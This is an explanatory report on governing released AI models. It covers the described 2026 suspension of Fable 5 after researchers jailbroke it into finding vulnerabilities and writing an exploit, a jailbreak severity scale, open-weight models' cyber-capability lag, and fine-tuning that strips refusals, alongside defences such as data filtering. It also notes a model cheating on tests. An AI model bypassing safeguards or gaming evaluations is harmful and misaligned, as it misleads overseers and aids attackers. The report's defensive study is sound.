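A developer also needs a plan for when safeguards fail or users find a dangerous new use for the model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, based their plan on the way companies respond to cyberattacks. Under it, the developer decides in advance which threats to watch for, what evidence would trigger a response and who has authority to act. It also arranges fallbacks for customers who could not safely lose the service.

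After release, the developer looks for trouble in its own logs, in further tests of the model and in outside sources such as news reports. Staff assess how serious a case is and pass the worst to senior decision-makers. If they decide to act, they have five kinds of restriction to choose from:

- blocking particular users, or allowing only approved ones
- limiting how often people can use the model
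- removing abilities or features, such as fine-tuning or long context
- forbidding certain uses, such as high-stakes applications
- shutting the model down

Afterwards the developer repairs the fault, restores the service and investigates what went wrong. Some restrictions can take effect automatically, which helps when a failure spreads faster than people can meet to discuss it.

One of their invented cases shows why a company might not need to withdraw the whole model. A developer raises the number of requests that users can send each hour, which makes autonomous agents practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that people are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The developer brings back the old limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services, and lifts it several months later, after identifying the people responsible and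 adding other restrictions.

The decision to withdraw a model is much harder once people depend on it. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers had built anything on them. Withdrawing a model after six months could break customers' products and drive those customers to a competitor. O'Brien and colleagues worried that a careful company would lose ground to a careless one, and suggested regulation, industry standards or financial incentives to make withdrawal easier. They also advised developers to reserve the right in their contracts to restrict a model, though none of these measures works for models that users can download.

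### The suspension of Fable 5

The best-documented withdrawal of a leading model, in June 2026, was not the developer's choice. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

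Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Glasswing partners, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the information reached officials through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Bove (2026), citing Politico, reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

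At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Older models such as Opus 4.8 stayed available. In O'Brien and colleagues' terms, the government ordered a restriction on certain users, which Anthropic was equipped to carry out only through a shutdown.

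The government never published its evidence. Reuters saw a copy of the letter, in which Lutnick said the reason was fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) summarises press reports that the bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted cyber abilities, including finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits.

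Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described a much smaller problem. It called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known, and complained that the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic's fuller account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had exposed no ability unique to its strongest models and had reached only into the safety margin, where the classifiers block work that is probably harmless.

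This is good evidence about what Amazon's researchers had obtained. Kimi K2.7 comes from a Chinese company, so Chinese intelligence officers already had a domestic alternative for these tasks. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. But the tests covered only the results in Amazon's report, and don't prove that nobody could have taken the same bypass further. AISI's testers had extended their own jailbreak considerably in two days. Officials may have feared something similar, or had information they could not share, but without their evidence outsiders can't tell whether they took a justified precaution or overreacted.

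Politics complicates the question. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says it is unclear why the government singled out Anthropic's models, and notes speculation that it was targeting the company. Earlier that year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department had designated it a supply-chain risk.

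### How the models came back

The government eased the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. According to Bove, the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, returned first, probably because Anthropic already knew who its users were. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

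In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but that is weak evidence of how well it would block a new technique. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but in the earlier example, even a rise in the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.6% would block another 10,000 harmless requests.

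The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which had ordered the suspension. If Anthropic's account is fair, the department's own experts did not think the original safeguards were weak, though they could still have considered the model too dangerous to deploy without the improved ones.

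Anthropic also made three promises, listed in Lutnick's letter of 30 June: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Spencer Fane points out that Commerce reserved the right to restore the controls if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. The letter set no criteria for doing so and gave the company no right to a hearing or an appeal.

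### Whether access to a model is an export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security notes that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. This letter was the first to cover every foreign national.

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities provide some factual basis for the finding of risk, but knows of no precedent for turning a rule about particular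 countries into a worldwide ban.

It is harder to determine whether anything was exported. Fable 5's weights stay with the developer, and a user abroad receives only the model's answers. Earlier proposals had covered the export of weights, whereas this order covered the use of a model. Commerce had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

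The government could reply that an answer from the model may contain controlled technical knowledge. US law already treats sharing such knowledge with a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". Reddie, a policy researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, considers the question unsettled. The argument seems stronger for an answer that contains a new exploit than for one that corrects a spreadsheet, but the order covered both.

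On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick to explain his legal authority for the order and the technical evidence behind it (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Commerce had tested those models to the same standard, and whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's authority. Spencer Fane also sees a conflict between the order and the president's executive order of 2 June, which disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

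Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nearly all new releases would have to stop. AISI's testing supports this argument, since it has found far broader jailbreaks in every system it has tested. A workable rule has to distinguish serious jailbreaks from minor ones.

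### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic proposed such a rule after the suspension, in a draft it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria and adds up the scores. The last column applies the criteria to Amazon's bypass, using Anthropic's account of it.

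| Criterion | What raises the score | Amazon's bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Takes attackers further beyond their existing tools | Zero, since weaker models gave the same results |
| Breadth | Works on more targets and kinds of attack | Low: several vulnerabilities, but one kind of work |
| Ease of weaponisation | Needs less skill and fewer attempts to use | Probably high, since the request was simple |
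| Discoverability | Is easier for an attacker to obtain | Probably high, for the same reason |

A score of zero for capability gain ends the calculation, so the bypass would be rated CJS-0 however easy it was to use. An official who believed the press reports would score it much higher. If the bypass did unlock the model's ability to find unknown flaws and write exploits for them, the capability gain would be high, and a simple technique would raise the total towards the top of the scale. The disagreement is therefore almost entirely about whether other available models can do the same thing, which an independent laboratory could test in days.

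A jailbreak's severity has to be judged against the tools available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw. Severity can therefore fall as other models improve, even if the developer fixes nothing.

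Stopping at zero can understate the danger of a bypass. Researchers who discover one may try it on a few easy tasks and report it at once, as they should, and it would then score zero even if it also worked on much harder tasks. An assessor can raise the final level when the formula understates the danger, for instance if there is no quick fix, but cannot lower it. This helps only if someone tests the method further before settling on a score. The company that wrote the draft had also just lost 18 days of sales to a bypass its own formula would rate as harmless, which is a good reason to have someone else do the scoring.

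Fable 5.1, released in September, has a wider safety margin than Fable 5 because it is better at hacking, but Anthropic reports that it wrongly blocks fewer requests than Fable 5 did at launch. The company has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. AISI's testers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards within hours. AISI did not test Fable 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, so any weakness AISI finds now will be in a model the public is already using.

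## How quickly capabilities spread, and how that is measured

A developer can withdraw its own model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but it can't withdraw a rival's model with the same abilities. A restriction therefore keeps an ability out of reach only until others acquire it, which can happen in four ways. The developer can publish the weights (open release), or somebody can steal or leak them. A competitor can train its own model on the original's outputs (distillation), or build an equally capable model by itself (independent reproduction).

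Anderljung and colleagues collected five cases in 2023:

| Original model | What followed | Channel | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN, which generates realistic faces | Nvidia published its own model | Open release | Immediate |
| LLaMA, Meta's language model | Users posted the weights online | Leak | About 1 week |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca, from Stanford University | Distillation | About 3 months |
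| GPT-3 | Gopher, from DeepMind | Independent reproduction | About 7 months |
| AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model of protein structure | OpenFold, from a group of researchers | Independent reproduction | About 2 years |

The times are not strictly comparable. DeepMind seems to have developed Gopher seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3 but did not announce it for another year, so the public saw a gap of 19 months. Alpaca was an attempt to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600 and did not necessarily match it. Anderljung and colleagues said that the cases may not be typical and that some are harmless or beneficial.

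These channels can also be combined. Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA weights on answers from another OpenAI model. They later took Alpaca offline because of its cost and safety concerns, but the code and instructions to rebuild it stayed on the web. A more serious case may have occurred in 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, of distilling Anthropic's models. If Kratsios is right, some of a closed model's skills reached the public through distillation and then open release, without anyone stealing its weights.

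### The falling cost of training

Independent reproduction gets easier because training a model to a given level gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute this to better hardware and better algorithms:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

f_h converts dollars into computing operations and f_a converts operations into performance, so gains in the two multiply. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that AI chips doubled in operations per dollar about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. In image recognition, the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022, a 2.5-fold gain each year. Together, these gains cut the cost of reaching a fixed accuracy about 3.6-fold a year. Actual prices fell at a similar rate. Training a classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of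 labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Suppose that a capability first costs C and that the cost falls r-fold each year. After t years it costs C/r^t, so someone with a budget of B can afford it after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

If a model first cost $100 million and costs fall threefold a year, a developer with a budget of $1 million would wait ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years, to afford it. At the 3.6-fold annual rate from Pilz and colleagues' figures, the wait would be about 3.6 years. That rate comes from data up to 2022 and mostly reflects image recognition, so it may not hold for today's language models. The wait would be 6.6 years if costs only halved each year, and 2 years if they fell tenfold.

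Capabilities have recently spread much faster than this calculation implies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5, released less than six months later. It labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. The two models have similar scores on Epoch AI's general index of capability (150 and 148, with overlapping error ranges), although by these estimates Kimi K2.5 used about one-eleventh of the compute. At the 2.5-fold yearly gain from algorithms, that reduction should have taken more than two and a half years. Distillation or faster algorithmic progress than in image recognition could explain part of the difference. Moonshot may also have tuned its model to the kinds of test in the index.

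### The cost of use

Once any developer publishes a model with the capability, everyone else pays only to run it, so a person with $1 million doesn't usually have to wait for training to become affordable. The most important budget in the formula is therefore that of the richest developer willing to publish its weights, and that budget may not be far below the leader's. At the 3.6-fold rate, a developer with half the leader's budget would catch up in about six and a half months.

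Running a model has also become cheaper. The lowest list price for a model about as capable as GPT-4 fell roughly 60-fold in 45 months, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Part of the fall comes from using chips better. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) point out in *The Epoch Brief* that the speed at which hardware runs a model can improve much more than its raw computing speed. However, GPT-4's level of ability is now old, and prices can also go up, as when DeepSeek more than doubled its output price in August 2026.

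Many people who can download a model can't run it on their own machines. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than a home computer can hold, so most users have to rent servers. Smaller models catch up later. In its collection *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI reports that it found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

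### Why the leaders stay ahead

Cheaper training helps the leaders as well as those behind them. Pilz and colleagues call the fall in the cost of reaching a given level of performance the access effect, and the rise in the performance a given budget can achieve the performance effect. If a new algorithm halves the compute a model needs, a small company can build last year's best model for half the price, while the leader can build a better one on its existing budget. Leaders can widen the gap by raising their spending faster than others or keeping their best algorithms secret. The gap narrows when performance approaches a ceiling. For example, classifiers of handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget can barely improve them.

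Pilz and colleagues concluded that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the largest investors and spread later. This supports rules that focus on a few large developers, at least for a time. But a leading developer's advantage doesn't by itself protect anyone from less capable models. An older model that can break into a hospital's network puts the hospital at risk even if a much better model exists, unless somebody uses the better one to find and fix the network's weaknesses first.

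### AISI's measurements of the lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated this lag for cyberattack capabilities in July 2026, using tests of DeepSeek's V4-Pro and of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 of its self-contained tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then looked for closed models with similar scores and compared release dates.

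GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it.

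AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months. Its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had given 6 to 10 months. AISI treats the network attacks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. A stalled attack is also hard to interpret, since the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to sustain a long plan.

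The open-weight models were cheaper too, at the developers' advertised prices. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

| Closed model | Cost per task | Open-weight model | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | $15.17 | GLM-5.2 | $6.12 |
| Opus 4.5 | $12.50 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | $0.28 |

An attacker who waited four or five months for an open-weight model would have paid 60% less in one case and 98% less in the other. AISI used other providers to run the open-weight models, so actual costs may differ.

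### Kimi K3

AISI's July estimate left open whether open-weight models would soon match the large advances of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Kimi K3 provided some early evidence. Moonshot released it on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes it as strong but still well behind the best American models.

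On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, the most capable American models completed an average of 28.5 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had already done so, and the best two succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts.

The size of the lag depends on which of these results one uses. Kimi K3's average is close to the 16 steps that Opus 4.6 managed, which implies a lag of between five and six months. But Opus 4.6 never finished the attack. The first model that did was Mythos Preview, which was announced less than four months before Kimi K3's weights were due, so comparing completed attacks implies a shorter lag. One success in ten is weak evidence, though, because it is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. The average can also mislead, because the steps are not equally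 hard. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that the later ones require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that stops at step 17 of 32 has probably done less than half of the work.

Kimi K3 was further behind at writing exploits. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws and gives credit for each stage, from triggering the flaw to running the attacker's own code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not reach the final stage on any flaw, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

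Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. The testers had switched off the filters around the American models, which an ordinary customer can't do, to measure the models' full ability. The practical gap is therefore smaller than the measured lag for a criminal without special access, who has to choose between an open-weight model that complies and a stronger closed model that often refuses.

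### Estimates of general capability

Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from benchmarks in many subjects, to measure how far open-weight models lag behind the leading model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date when the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI study found an average lag of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

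Epoch AI used a lenient test for whether an open-weight model had caught up. It repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and counted the model as caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring a strictly higher score would have given a lag of six months. Epoch AI also thinks its estimate of the lag may be too low because closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

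Researchers have since tested newer models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's cyber index in October to assess GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used a general index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis to estimate the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports tests of the same model on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The table also includes CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026).

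| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Long network attack | Almost 7 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| Epoch AI, May | Best on each day | General | 4 |
| Barry, October | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |
| Raschka, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 2 at release, 3 by December |
| AISI, December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Long network attacks | About 5 |

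The last figure is the time from Mythos 5's release in June to the publication of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights. Neither model completed the hardest new network. AISI concluded that the lag had stayed roughly the same since July.

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the variation in measured lag comes from the choice of tasks. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a benchmark for detecting software flaws. This was slightly ahead of Mythos 5, so that test alone would suggest no lag. But on ExploitBench GLM-5.3 scored only 54.4%, against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI similarly found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, beat Opus 4, from May of that year, in mathematics but was behind it in hacking.

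Public benchmarks tend to favour open-weight models. *How far behind are open models*, which covers 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Developers may train towards well-known tests, or their questions may have ended up in the training data.

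Lags also tend to be longer on long tasks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks open-weight models can look strong on benchmarks but generalise less well to unfamiliar problems (*Import AI 465*). Small differences in reliability per step could also lengthen the lag, because they compound over a long attack.

The testers' methods also affect the results. AISI did not try to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models when AISI raised the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks. The lower limit could have hidden some of the closed models' lead, since newer models often gain more from a large budget. Cheating can also inflate scores. In October, the testing firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 had cheated to reach some of its correct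 answers (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*).

Estimates of the lag also depend on the dates used to measure it. Raschka counts from the day a closed model became publicly available. Mythos Preview went to selected partners in April, two months before the public got Fable 5, so counting from restricted releases can give a longer lag. The lag also grows between open-weight releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were released and 93 days behind on 3 December, because no better open-weight model had appeared. An estimate made on the day an open-weight model is released therefore gives the shortest lag, while Epoch AI's average includes the time between releases.

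Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using a single set of benchmarks to compare models across several years. Old benchmarks become too easy to separate the leading models, and new ones are too hard for older models.

### Months and ability

A shorter lag in months doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gap in ability, because the gap also depends on how fast models are improving. Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by 4.4 months, based on METR's measurements of the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate. For closed models, this length was doubling every 5.5 months, so the best closed model could handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight model could (2^(4.4/5.5)).

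The same conversion works roughly for AISI's figures. At the doubling time of 8 months that AISI estimated in November 2025, a lag of 8 months, the middle of its range for that year, means that frontier models could handle tasks twice as long as open-weight models could. At the revised doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 5.5 months, the middle of the newer range, means tasks 2.25 times as long. On this rough calculation, open-weight models improved fast enough to stay about the same distance behind a faster-moving frontier, but not to close the gap in ability.

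Attackers benefit from that improvement even if the gap stays the same. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates, for about $1,000 per version of the browser.

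## Whether downloadable models can be made resistant to misuse

When someone runs GLM-5.3 on their own server to turn a Firefox fix into an exploit, Z.ai can't see or block the request. AISI points out that nobody can impose classifiers, monitoring or account bans on every copy of a published model. A company that hosts an open-weight model can add its own classifier, but a criminal who has the weights can run the model without it. The only safeguards that come with the weights are the model's trained refusals and the gaps in what it learned.

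### Why refusals are cheap to undo

Refusal training is a form of fine-tuning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025; not the O'Brien who wrote *Deployment corrections*) quotes earlier research that found fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around abilities that survive underneath. Someone with the weights only has to retrain the wrapper, which takes far less data and computing than teaching a model virology from scratch.

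In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained a copy of the company's own open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with unsafe requests. The copy's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. People have also posted "uncensored" copies of many open-weight models, so an unskilled user can download one.

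Some leading open-weight models refuse few requests even before anyone alters them. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, and it refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking benchmark. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits as an agent. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, but a few repeat attempts overcame the refusals.

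GLM-5.2 looks better in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied the November release of Beam, the company's first open-weight model. Reflection AI tested the models with conversations written by people, some openly harmful and others framed to look innocent. The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused or answered with something safer.

| Model | Cyberattack | Biological weapons |
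|---|---|---|
| Beam | 89% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81% | 78% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72% | 57% |
| GLM-5.3 | 65% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 44% |

GLM-5.2 probably did worse in SaferAI's test because benchmark tasks resemble ordinary technical work more than a request for a weapon does. It refused at most 36% of the requests in BioTIER, a set of high-risk biology requests from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. A model's refusal rate therefore depends heavily on the questions, and it applies only to the copy the developer released.

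In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks as a precaution because of the model's hacking skill, and tested and strengthened its controls in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). GLM-5.3 still refused fewer cyberattack requests than its predecessor in Reflection AI's test, although some of the new controls may apply only to Z.ai's own service.

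### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker cannot recover knowledge that a model never learned. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. They used all the data for some models and a filtered version for others. They flagged documents that contained at least two keywords linked to dual-use biology. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. A milder filter passed the flagged documents from the final phase to a classifier, which kept nearly half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

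The researchers tested the filtered models with WMDP-Bio, a set of fairly harmless questions used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making biological weapons. On one version of the test, the models did no better than chance. Their scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading did not measurably drop.

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps (updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training withstood. But the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get. The WMDP questions and documents cost over $200,000 to produce, and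 truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. Nobody yet knows how much of it an attacker would need.

Filtering doesn't help when the missing information is in the prompt. The researchers had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asking for questions that non-experts would find hard on their own but trivial with the abstract in front of them. Given the abstract, the filtered models answered well. Circuit breaking, which is applied after training and disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, blocked these answers, but fine-tuning quickly undid it, even on harmless Wikipedia text. None of the defences, alone or combined, withstood fine-tuning together with a helpful passage in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the passage could also read it without a model.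 This is less reassuring if the model can search hundreds of papers and combine what it finds.

Later work has made filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth. Both gaps widened with model size, which is encouraging because one might expect a larger model to infer more of the missing material.

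In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in. They filtered the data and pushed the model away from medical knowledge during the same training run. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss, a much larger model. It reused an earlier filter for weapons-related text and roughly halved the data from several biology sources. Yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Halving the data is much weaker than removing it, because half of the virology papers, for example, is still a lot of training data.

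*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls data filtering "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release". Some developers of specialised biological models already use it. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data, and ESM3-open's developers excluded many viral proteins. Another technique confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the network during training. The developer can then delete that part before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted users.

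Reflection AI did not go as far with Beam, a model with 501 billion parameters. It used general filters to remove sexual content, sensitive personal information and duplicates, but postponed filters tailored to particular harms until future models. Beam scored 61% on a test of laboratory knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, the highest of 13 open-weight models by a fraction of a point. A score of 31% was enough to beat the typical expert.

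### Training a model to resist tampering

A developer might prefer to keep useful biology knowledge in the model and make the finished model hard to retrain for harm. Tamirisa and colleagues proposed a method for this called TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves little. They reported that TAR was the first method to withstand the rigorous attacks they tried, and concluded that making models resistant to tampering was tractable.

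TAR did much worse in later tests by two other groups, which found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison for these reasons and because training it was expensive and easily went wrong.

According to *TamperBench* (2026), researchers who propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but when others attack such defences, the best last only several hundred. The benchmark tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, and the defences added after pre-training largely failed. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion.

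Defenders must choose which attacks to train against before release, but attackers can keep trying new ones afterwards. The same caution applies to the filtering results, because O'Brien and colleagues devised the attacks on their own models. They acknowledge that a different attack might work better, and published the models so that others could look for one. Rathi and Radford, working separately, found that filtering was about ten times as robust to fine-tuning as a leading method for removing knowledge after training. Filtering therefore has support from more than one team, unlike TAR.

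### Testing the worst case before release

If no safeguard can be relied on to survive, a developer can remove the safeguards itself and measure what the model can do without them. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues studied how capable a skilled attacker could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and whether the result would go beyond what people could already get. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. OpenAI played the attacker, using its best training methods.

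The researchers compared the retrained model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its High threshold in both fields.

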